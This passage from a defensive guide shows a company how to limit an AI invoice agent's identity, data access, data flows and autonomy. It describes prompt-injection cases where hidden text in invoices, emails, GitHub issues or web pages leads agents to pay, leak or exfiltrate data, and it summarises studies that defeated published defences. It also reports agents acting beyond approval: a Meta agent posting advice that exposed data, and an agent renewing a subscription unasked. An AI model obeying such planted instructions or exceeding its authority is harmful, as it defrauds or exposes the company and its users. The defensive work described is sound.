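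A company can fix all this and still end up with shared credentials. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for missing information. If the agent asks for a password and the user types it in, the agent can impersonate the user again. The protocol's documentation warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

### A delegated request, step by step

OpenAI recommends giving the agent a token for each task, which it exchanges for narrower tokens as it needs them. A token is a small piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. A run of the invoice agent might go like this:

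1. A clerk signs in through the company's single sign-on and asks the agent to process the morning's invoices.
2. The agent's runtime, the running copy of its software, proves what it is. The platform it runs on checks which program is running and where, and issues it a short-lived certificate.
3. The company's token service issues a task token for this clerk, this runtime and the task of matching invoices.
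4. When the agent needs to look up a purchase order, the harness exchanges the task token for a second token, which lasts ten minutes and works only for reading purchase orders.
5. The accounting system checks the second token and returns the order.

A simplified version of the second token might contain these fields:

| Field | Name in the token | Value |
|---|---|---|
| User | `sub` | `clerk-17` |
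| Agent | `act` | `invoice-agent` |
| Audience | `aud` | `purchase-orders` |
| Scope | `scope` | `orders:read` |
| Expiry | `exp` | 4 December 2026, 09:40 |

The token service signs the token, so the accounting system can detect any alteration. The accounting system then checks that the token is meant for purchase orders, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers the request. It may also check data access by confirming that both the clerk and the agent have the right to see this particular order. The harness handles the token throughout, and the model never sees it.

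If a thief copies this token at 09:35, they can read purchase orders for five minutes but cannot request a payment or open payroll. With the finance manager's password, they could do both until somebody noticed.

Short expiry times also limit how long a token can be used after the company disables the agent. Many systems check a signed token without contacting the service that issued it, which is fast but means they may accept a token that should no longer work. If the company disables the agent at 09:31, the accounting system may keep accepting this token until it expires at 09:40. Revoking the credential is separate from stopping the task, and the company needs to be able to do both.

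How much the runtime proves in step 2 depends on the platform. An ordinary certificate might show which program is running on which server, but not which model the program uses. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that covers the model too. Omega computes a digital fingerprint of each component, including the agent's code, the model and any fine-tuning, and combines the fingerprints into one identity. The hardware attests to this identity, so a company can check it even if it does not trust the cloud provider.

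Researchers found that when each agent had its own protected virtual machine, each machine took about 18 seconds to start. Omega avoids the delay by running many agents inside one protected machine, and it measures only the parts that change. Omega is probably more than an accounts department needs, but it could suit a bank whose agents run in another company's cloud.

Older accounting software may be unable to read tokens. The company can then put a gateway in front of it, which checks the agent's token and uses the software's own password to pass on permitted requests. The agent must not be able to bypass the gateway or read that password, since either would let it use a shared account again.

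The manufacturer can now complete the identity row:

| Field | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, `invoice-agent`. It acts for the clerk who starts a run, or for the accounts team when an email starts one. It never uses a person's login. | The token service, which issues tokens lasting at most ten minutes; staff logins, which need a second factor that the agent does not have |

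### What the standards cover

Published standards cover most of these steps. Several of them build on OAuth 2.0, which lets one program get limited access to another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Apps use it, for example, when they show a screen requesting access to your calendar.

| Standard | What it contributes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Exchanges one token for another and records who is acting for whom | Published in 2020 |
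| SPIFFE | Gives each running program an identity it can prove | Established, with open-source software that implements it |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across different platforms | In development |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | Ties a token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless alone | Published in 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail, such as an amount and a payee | Published in 2023 |
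| Transaction Tokens | Passes on who started a request as it moves between internal systems | Draft, nearly through its working group |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Sets out how to combine existing standards for agents | Draft, adopted by a working group in 2026 |

The tokens in the invoice example are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. With DPoP, the harness also holds a secret key and uses it to sign a short proof for each request. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce the proof. DPoP does not help against prompt injection, because a misled agent still sends its requests through the real harness, which signs them with the real key.

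An ordinary scope is a label such as `payments:request`, which covers any payment to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests would let the company permit a request for a £1,840 payment to a particular supplier against a particular order. The standard is of little use unless the payment system is changed to understand and enforce those details.

The unfinished standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) reached its eleventh numbered version in July. The working group has agreed on the text and is due to submit it in December to the steering group that approves standards.

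*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft that applies OAuth and WIMSE to agents and identifies gaps, without defining new protocols. Version 03 appeared on 6 July 2026, and the WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The IETF has not yet approved a standard for agents, so a buyer whose vendor claims to follow "the IETF agent standard" should ask which draft the vendor means.

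Guidance on protecting tokens is more developed. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on preventing their misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are meant for government agencies and cloud providers, but a private company could use much of the advice.

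Deployment may hold companies back more than missing standards do. In a reply to NIST's request for information, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains several identity standards, says that users and agents expect finely detailed permissions, while the systems that would supply them are "still maturing". A manufacturer with fifteen-year-old accounting software, for example, may face this problem.

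### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026 it proposed doing this for agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which consists largely of questions. Should an agent's identity details be fixed, or change with each task? How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action? How can a company tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation? How should the company set least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do?

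Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. The candidate uses are everyday office work, security analysis and software development. The invoice agent would fit because the manufacturer runs it, even though it reads outsiders' emails. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover an agent that a supplier sent to negotiate with the invoice agent.

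Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the proposal covers SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could help a company remove a retired agent from every system at once and avoid leaving a forgotten account that another program could use.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the project. NIST drew on these comments for its post *Back to the Future*, which it followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), links to a summary of the comments and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The demonstration is still being planned, so companies have no NCCoE reference design to copy, but they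 can use the proposal's questions in their own security reviews.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the invoice agent passes each attachment to a second agent, which reads scanned documents and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. The clerk has delegated work to the invoice agent, which has delegated part of it to the document reader. Each agent should receive only the part of the delegator's authority that its own task needs. If A₀ is the set of actions the clerk may take, A₁ the invoice agent's set and A₂ the document reader's, then

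A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂.

The clerk may read purchase orders, request payments and update suppliers' contact details. The invoice agent may read orders and request payments. The document reader may open one attachment. Expiry times should shrink in the same way, so that the reader's token never outlasts the invoice agent's.

Sharing the invoice agent's token with the document reader is easier than giving the reader its own identity, but it lets the reader request payments, which it doesn't need to do to read scans. A hidden instruction in a scanned invoice could then trigger a payment request. The logs also become misleading, because the payment system attributes the reader's requests to the invoice agent.

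The document reader could instead use a broad account of its own. The payment system would then identify the reader correctly and accept its request as valid, but nothing in the request would link it to the invoice agent or the clerk, so the company could not tell whether anyone had asked for it.

OAuth Token Exchange can record the whole chain by placing earlier agents' names inside the token. Under the standard, those names are informational only, and the receiving system should base its decision on the current agent and the token's main fields. Recording the chain therefore does not reduce anyone's authority. The token service has to limit authority by refusing to issue a token with more authority than the one it received.

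*Transaction Tokens* (Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that address part of this problem by preserving the user's identity, the program's identity and the details of the authorisation through a series of calls. The tokens work within a single trust domain, roughly the systems under one organisation's control, so they would not cover a document reader run by an outside company.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for agents that needs no new kind of token. Its April version adds one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it. An agent that works independently may leave the second field empty. For the manufacturer's night runs, an auditor would then have to find the responsible person in the inventory, which works only if somebody keeps it current. The proposal is a long way from becoming a standard, and its May version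 was due to expire on 23 November.

SpruceID, which sells digital credentials that an agent can carry between organisations, recommends them because it argues that OAuth and SPIFFE do not fully handle delegation chains. WorkOS, another identity vendor, also sees the gap. It notes that NIST treats long chains as an open question and tells companies that depend on them to "expect to pioneer". A company that can manage with one level of delegation should probably stop there for now.

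Limiting the document reader's authority does not stop it from passing harmful instructions to the invoice agent, whatever the token format. If a scanned invoice contains a hidden instruction to request a payment, the reader cannot carry it out, but it may copy the instruction into the summary it returns. The invoice agent, which has more authority, may then request the payment. It should therefore treat the reader's output as no more trustworthy than the original scan.

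Revocation also gets harder as chains grow. Cancelling the invoice agent's task token may not affect a token the document reader already holds. OpenAI advises companies to verify that they have contained delegated work rather than assume it stopped when the agent that started it did.

### A correctly identified agent can still do the wrong thing

Suppose the manufacturer has done all of this well. A supplier resends a paid invoice with a new invoice number and a hidden instruction to treat it as new. The agent requests a second payment, and every identity check passes because the clerk has signed in, the runtime has been verified as the approved software, and the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for payment requests.

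These checks establish who is asking and what kind of request they may make, but not whether a particular request is right. As OpenAI puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority". The checks would not stop the invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription without permission, because it is the real agent and its credential is valid.

NIST calls identity standards the foundation for securing agents, which is a weaker claim than saying identity is enough. Some readers of the post still thought it left too much out. One commented that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that a company can know every identity and approve every permission, and still lose track of whether the work stays within what somebody originally authorised.

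SpruceID argues that narrow permissions limit what an agent misled by prompt injection can do. This is true, but the protection comes from the permissions, while identity makes it possible to assign them to the right agent.

Omega proves an agent's identity more thoroughly than most companies ever will, but Bodea and colleagues still assume that a component behaves as expected once it has been verified, and they do not try to defend against someone compromising it afterwards. Verifying that the approved model is running also doesn't show that the model has understood an invoice correctly. Omega therefore uses a separate policy system, outside the agent, to check the agent's dealings with tools and other agents. In the researchers' tests, this system blocked a range of known attacks on agents' tools.

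More detailed tokens do not remove the need for such checks. With Rich Authorization Requests, the token service could issue permission for one payment of £1,840 to one supplier. But if the agent supplies the figure, a misled agent can request a token that matches the fraudulent invoice exactly, and the token will be valid. The payment system still has to compare the request with the purchase order and with what the company has already paid.

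## Limiting what data the agent can read and where it can send it

Once the invoice agent has its own account and short-lived tokens, every system it calls can recognise it and show it different records from those a clerk sees. The data row of the boundary specification sets what the agent may read, what it may keep and where it may send data. This row is harder to fill in than the identity row because much of what an agent can read depends on decisions people made years earlier for other purposes.

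### How an agent gets access that nobody chose

An agent often gets its access from its user. People collect permissions as they change jobs and seldom lose any, a problem NIST calls "entitlements creep". If a clerk who once worked in personnel can still open disciplinary files, an agent with the clerk's full rights can open them too.

A connector may give an agent access to a whole service when it needs only a small part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person asking. Sometimes the service has no narrower option. An API key, for example, usually gives access to everything the API offers.

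Company search is a less obvious route to sensitive data. A search tool indexes files in advance, typically through an account that can open nearly all of them. Suppose somebody in personnel accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019. If the tool checks each user's permissions, it will still show the spreadsheet to everyone, because the permissions are wrong. If it doesn't check them, anyone who can query the agent can get whatever the indexing account could open.

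An agent's memory can also carry data from one person to another. If the agent handles a restricted order for the finance manager and saves a note about it, a clerk may later see the contents, even though the accounting system would have blocked them from opening the order.

Old approvals are the last common route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on its stored authorisation decisions. The attacker can therefore use account-management functions that should need a fresh check on every request, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

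Companies had these problems before they had agents, but old mistakes mattered less when few people came across them. Nobody browses a shared drive of 200,000 files. But if a clerk asks an agent about payments to staff, it can search the whole drive and quote the salary spreadsheet within seconds, even though the clerk wasn't looking for it. NIST expects agents to make over-broad access worse because they work faster and at a larger scale than people, and may try several unexpected paths to a goal.

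The company should correct the old permissions, but that can take years. It can give the agent a narrow grant much sooner.

### Combining the permissions

An agent acting for a user should be able to read a record only if the user may read it, the company has granted the agent that kind of record, and the current task needs it. In terms of sets:

allowed data = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's scope

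The symbol ∩ means only what all the sets have in common. Suppose a clerk starts the invoice agent on an invoice from a steel bracket supplier.

| Record | Clerk may read it | Agent's grant covers it | Task needs it | Agent may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bracket supplier's purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A competing supplier's purchase order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff expense claims | Yes | No | No | No |
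| A restricted order for brackets for an unannounced product | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent's grant excludes expense claims, and the task excludes the competitor's order. Excluding that order removes one way for the agent to leak one supplier's prices to another, a leak that nothing prevented when the company first mapped the agent's reach. The restricted order is relevant to the invoice, but this clerk isn't allowed to see it, so the agent has to stop and pass the invoice to a manager.

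The scope has to come from something the invoice's text cannot change. If the model chooses the scope, a hidden line in the invoice can name the competitor's order, and the agent may request it. The mail system could instead match the sender's verified address to a vendor record before the model reads anything, and limit the run to that vendor's records. An attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox could then reach that supplier's records but not its competitors'.

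No user is signed in during night runs. If the company dropped the user's rights from the formula for these runs, the agent could read more at night than during the day, including the restricted order. The company could instead use the rights of an ordinary member of the accounts team.

Some agents rely on their own grant alone. The calendar bot would then tell an intern when the directors are meeting to discuss redundancies. This is the confused deputy problem, and the intersection prevents it for reading because it never includes anything outside the user's rights. If the agent relies on the user's rights alone, injected text can steer it to anything the user can open. The intersection only reduces that danger, because a misled agent can still misuse records that pass all three tests.

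### A tested version of the rule

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a wider set of limits. When several policies govern an agent, the system allows only the tools and data that every policy permits, applies the smallest budget, and keeps every requirement for human approval or audit evidence. The paper proves that the combined policy never allows more than any single policy does and is no stricter than the policies together require.

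Their rule for reading is close to the one above. An agent g may read a document d for a user u only if

class(d) ≤ C, u ∈ ACL(d), scope(d) ∩ Θ(g) ≠ ∅, and purpose ∈ P.

In words, the document must be no more sensitive than the ceiling C, the user must be on its access list (ACL), the document's business area must overlap with the agent's areas Θ(g), and the purpose of the request must be on an approved list P.

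This is looser than the three-way intersection in two ways. First, a document only needs to overlap with the agent's areas, so a finance agent could read a file marked as both finance and personnel if the other conditions held. (The researchers' rule for saving to memory is stricter and requires the note's whole scope to fall within those areas.) Second, a list of approved purposes is less specific than the scope of one task, so "invoice matching" would cover the competitor's order as well as the right one.

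The researchers compared their system with ordinary role-based permissions plus a list of approved tools, on 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a policy:

| | Roles and approved tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The word "held" matters because 121 of the 798 interventions on unsafe actions only asked a person for approval, and another 58 told the agent to save its work before its budget ran out. The comparison also favours the algebra, because Tripathi and colleagues wrote the workload to test their own rules and the simpler system could not take a document's sensitivity into account. A company that already enforces permissions on each document would probably gain less.

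The system caught 111 of 116 attempts to retrieve documents that the user or agent should not see. The researchers attribute the five misses mainly to mislabelled documents, and their proofs assume correct labels. The 2019 salary spreadsheet would pass the access-list test for every employee, so only the algebra's other conditions could block it.

### Reading and sending

Limits on reading determine what data the agent can obtain, and limits on flow determine where that data can go afterwards. The invoice agent needs both because it has good reason to read a supplier's bank details but none to send them to anyone.

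Flow limits, such as having a person approve every outgoing email, are not enough on their own because the agent could still read the records. If the model is hosted remotely, reading a record can also send it outside the company. OpenAI notes that the harness may pass prompts, retrieved documents and tool results to the model's provider, so a payroll file that the agent only opens may already have left the company's systems.

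The ways an agent can send data out are also easy to miss. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, whether it calls another service or loads an image. A link that the agent shows to a user can also contain data in its address, and clicking the link sends that data out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, access to private data, and a channel for sending that data out. In Willison's example, an email tells an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them.

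Meta's Agents Rule of Two leaves the designer to choose which of the three properties an agent gives up. An email assistant, for example, has three options:

- It reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- It works in a test environment that contains no sensitive data.
- It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the internet, then permanently lose the ability to send data out before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

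The invoice agent has to read untrusted text, because suppliers write the invoices, and it needs purchase orders to match them against. The remaining option is to restrict what it can send out. It could reply only to the address in the vendor record, and a person or the payment system could check each payment request.

These rules assume that nobody can reliably filter out malicious instructions, and the evidence supports this. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), an issue of Willison's newsletter, describes a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person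 competition defeated them all.

Willison called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available. But he soon added a note to *New prompt injection papers* saying that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe", because it can do harm even without private data. For example, if an agent reads strangers' emails and can delete files, a stranger could email it instructions to delete them.

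The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, regardless of degree. Access to one delivery note and access to the entire payroll both count as access to private data, although the consequences of a leak would be very different. Many useful agents need all three properties, so in practice the rule often results in a requirement for human approval. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background processes. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which is probably the right way to use it.

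### Five cases

*EchoLeak.* Willison's list of products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and files. In the 2025 flaw known as EchoLeak, an outsider's email could make Copilot leak data that its recipient could read, without the recipient clicking on anything. Organisations had let Copilot search on their staff's behalf, but EchoLeak let a stranger's email direct the search. Narrower file permissions would have reduced the loss, but containing it required a flow limit to stop text influenced by outside mail from reaching an outside address.

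GitHub's MCP server gave an agent all three parts of the trifecta at once. The agent could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in an issue to make the agent publish private material. The user had presumably approved the connection to GitHub as a whole, without considering that combination. A credential restricted to the one public project would have prevented the agent from reading the private code.

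Willison (2025) describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with agents. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in tiny text. These could lead the agent to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. Giving the agent access to the workspace had also given it access to the credentials stored there. Keeping the credentials elsewhere would have protected them, but protecting the code as well required limiting which sites the browser could open.

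In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft, to export data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. The tokens alone gave them access, so they did not need to mislead a model. Each customer had approved the connection between Drift and Salesforce, though perhaps without deciding how much data it could reach or how long it would last. Narrower permissions and a cap on bulk exports would have contained the theft, and the stolen tokens would have been useless if they had worked only from Drift's own systems.

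*Meta's internal agent.* The most recent case has the weakest source, a tutorial site. HackerNoobTips (2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without human approval. The advice was bad and set off events that exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta reportedly gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. If this account is right, blocking outside destinations would not have helped, because the data went to Meta's own staff. The systems holding the data needed to check whether each employee was allowed to see it, whatever the agent had advised.

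In four of the five cases, somebody had knowingly approved the access in some form. People had usually failed to consider how the permissions combined or who else might use them.

### Labels that travel with the data

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and uses them to decide which actions to allow.

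Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from an attacker, instructs the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Their system labels that email untrusted. Once the model has read it, the system blocks the agent from sending anything to an outside address, even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

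The labels describe two properties. Integrity is about whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and confidentiality is about who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label on both counts, so trusted text mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted. For confidentiality, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use lists of permitted readers and intersect them. The invoice agent's records might have these lists:

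- The bracket supplier's order: {accounts team, bracket supplier}
- The competitor's order: {accounts team, competitor}
- A reply based on both: {accounts team}

The mail system would block this reply from going to either supplier, so labels would stop the price leak even if the agent had read the wrong order.

Two rules can then apply to tool calls. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may be sent if every recipient is on the reader list of the data it contains. Kolluri and colleagues also allow a message if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, since a user may have good reason to share the data more widely.

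The payment test would make the invoice agent useless if applied strictly. The agent reads an untrusted invoice on every run, so it could never request a payment.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 address this problem: *CaMeL*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and *FIDES*, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, explains that *CaMeL* separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle. Both designs keep untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses which tools to call. The harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A separate, quarantined model with no tools can read the text and answer questions about it.

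In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can either receive answers from the quarantined model in a fixed format or open the variable and read the text itself. If the planner opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted, and the system restricts what the planner can do next.

For the invoice agent, the quarantined model could return only an order number and an amount. Its output would have no field for a hidden instruction to pay a new account. The amount could still be false, so the payment system would have to compare it with the purchase order.

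Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1. With the policies off, its extra mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

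These models are old, and newer ones may cope better with the restrictions. The security result should stay valid longer than a filter's would, because the check depends on labels, not on recognising an attack from its wording. The labels and policies still have to be correct. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user, the tool descriptions and the agent's configuration are trustworthy, and they note that a model can make harmful mistakes even when all its data is trusted.

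### What the labels cost

According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this kind had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison was unfair because the protected agents had to finish without human help, while the unprotected agents acted as if a person had approved everything they did. Many companies require approval for consequential actions anyway, so Kolluri and colleagues also count how many approvals an agent needs. They find that even basic information-flow control can cut this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

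Their own system, *PRUDENTIA*, builds on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps the system would block. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals overall.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email approves that too. Vouching would work poorly for invoices, because the user would have to inspect each one closely enough to do much of the agent's work.

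Strict labels also spread, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "label explosion" in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. If the invoice agent read ten suppliers' orders in one session, it might be unable to write to any of those suppliers. Starting a new session for each invoice would avoid most of this spread.

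*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary labels by looking inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. Sightline examines this attention to estimate which inputs affected an output, and drops the labels of the others. In tests on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got through a policy that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data. However, Sightline accepts a small error rate, and when Xu and colleagues set that rate to 1%, it missed about 1% of the real influences. That might be acceptable for internal summaries, but it would be risky for payments, especially if an attacker could look for the inputs Sightline misses.

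*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of narrow answers to teams of agents. When an agent fails at a step, it normally explains why in free text, which a malicious agent can use to change the plan. In Kaer, the agent must choose a reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees nothing else it has written. On two OpenAI models, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, compared with 35.0% and 47.8% for a system with no defence. It completed only 64.3% and 65.7% of ordinary tasks, though this was more than the rival defence the researchers tested. The researchers designed the benchmark themselves, and Kaer is not designed to stop an agent from misusing tools it is allowed to use.

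*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using information-flow control in addition to least privilege. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that existing methods can slow agents down substantially and lack principled ways to relax labels when that would be safe. A company whose agent does one narrow job can get much of the benefit from simpler measures.

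### The invoice agent's data row

The manufacturer borrows two ideas from this research: a quarantined model to read the invoices, and a fixed list of messages. Its data row now has three parts:

| Field | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Data it may read | The invoice, and the orders, deliveries, payments and vendor record of the supplier that sent it, if the clerk may read them too | The accounting system, which checks every request; the mail system, which identifies the supplier |
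| Data it may keep | Order number, amount and outcome, for 90 days; no text from invoices | The memory store, which accepts only those fields |
| Where it may send data | Standard replies to the address in the vendor record; payment requests to the payment queue; model inputs to the approved provider | The mail system, the payment system and the harness's fixed connection to the provider |

The standard replies cover common problems, such as a missing order number or an amount that differs from the order. The agent cannot write its own text to suppliers, so it cannot send them a competitor's prices. The memory restrictions stop it from saving a hidden instruction and following it weeks later, although it could still save a wrong amount.

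The company loses some convenience. If a supplier asks why a payment was £212 short, the agent can only send a standard acknowledgement, and a clerk has to write the real answer.

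## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

The invoice agent can read one supplier's records and add payment requests to a queue. The company still has to decide which requests become payments without a person looking at them.

An agent's autonomy is the set of effects it can complete before an independent person or system must make a decision. The worst of these is the maximum completed effect. If a person releases every payment, the agent has no autonomy over payments, no matter how many steps it takes on its own to prepare them.

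An agent's autonomy is separate from its access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody supervising it. That agent has more autonomy than one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback.

Autonomy is also separate from capability. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision, because a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one do a simple task alone. A more capable model is therefore not enough reason to remove an approval gate.

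They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and the user may be another AI agent. This definition is too loose for a security limit, because a second agent that reads the same invoice is not independent of the first.

### A payment that every component permits

In OpenAI's example, limits on payee and amount can't stop the invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, because you can't tell from the payee or amount whether a payment creates a new commitment.

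The manufacturer can catch most such cases by requiring every payment to match an open purchase order. If the agent renews the subscription on its own, there is no order and the payment stops. But the vendor might send a renewal invoice that quotes last year's order, and if somebody forgot to close that order, the invoice would match. To catch that too, the purchasing team has to mark orders for subscriptions and other contracts in the accounting system, so that the payment system can send their invoices to a person.

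### Three scales of autonomy

Several organisations sort agents into levels of autonomy. The idea is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (November 2025) has four "scopes". The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework has four levels, named after jobs. Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

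| Level | AWS | Agentic Trust Framework | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *No agency:* the agent only reads | *Intern:* it observes and reports | *Operator:* the user directs everything |
| 2 | *Prescribed agency:* a person approves every action of consequence | *Junior:* it recommends, and a person approves | *Collaborator:* user and agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | *Supervised agency:* a person starts the task and the agent finishes it | *Senior:* it acts, then notifies people | *Consultant:* the agent leads and asks for the user's advice |
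| 4 | *Full agency:* the agent starts tasks itself | *Principal:* it acts alone within its domain | *Approver:* it asks only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | | | *Observer:* the user can only monitor |

AWS illustrates its scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In scope 1, it finds times when two colleagues are free, and the user books the meeting. In scope 2, it suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot. In scope 4, the agent reads a summary of a video call, sees that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it without anyone asking.

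Level numbers and role names mean different things on different scales. A level 3 agent on AWS's scale can finish its task without any approval, while a level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale still needs approval in risky situations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers one scale on which the "consultant" is the AI and another on which it is the user. A buyer whose vendor offers a "level 3 agent" should ask which scale the vendor means.

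A single level also hides how the agent's autonomy varies. The invoice agent reads purchase orders but doesn't change them, which is scope 1 behaviour. It waits for approval of large payments, as in scope 2, and completes small ones on a clerk's instruction, as in scope 3. At night an incoming email starts it, which is a feature of scope 4, even though its permissions are no wider than during the day.

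AWS points out that an agent can have high agency, meaning a wide range of permitted actions, and low autonomy, or the reverse. But its four scopes raise both together, from none to full, so neither combination fits. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, proposes extending the AWS matrix to several dimensions. In much earlier research on automation, Parasuraman and colleagues similarly extended Sheridan and Verplank's scale across four types of function, according to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026). A company can use levels to label agents in an inventory, but it needs to set limits for each action.

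### Sorting the actions

The company can do this in four steps:

1. List every action on the agent's map, including those that its tools offer but its task does not need.
2. Ask four questions about each one. Can the company undo it? How much money is at stake? Does it affect anyone outside the company? Does it commit the company to something new?
3. Assign it to one of four outcomes: *allow*, *allow with notice* (the agent acts and a person hears about it), *ask* (the action waits for a decision) or *forbid* (the agent may not do it even with approval).
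4. For each action that has to wait, name who decides and how the company would recover from a wrong decision.

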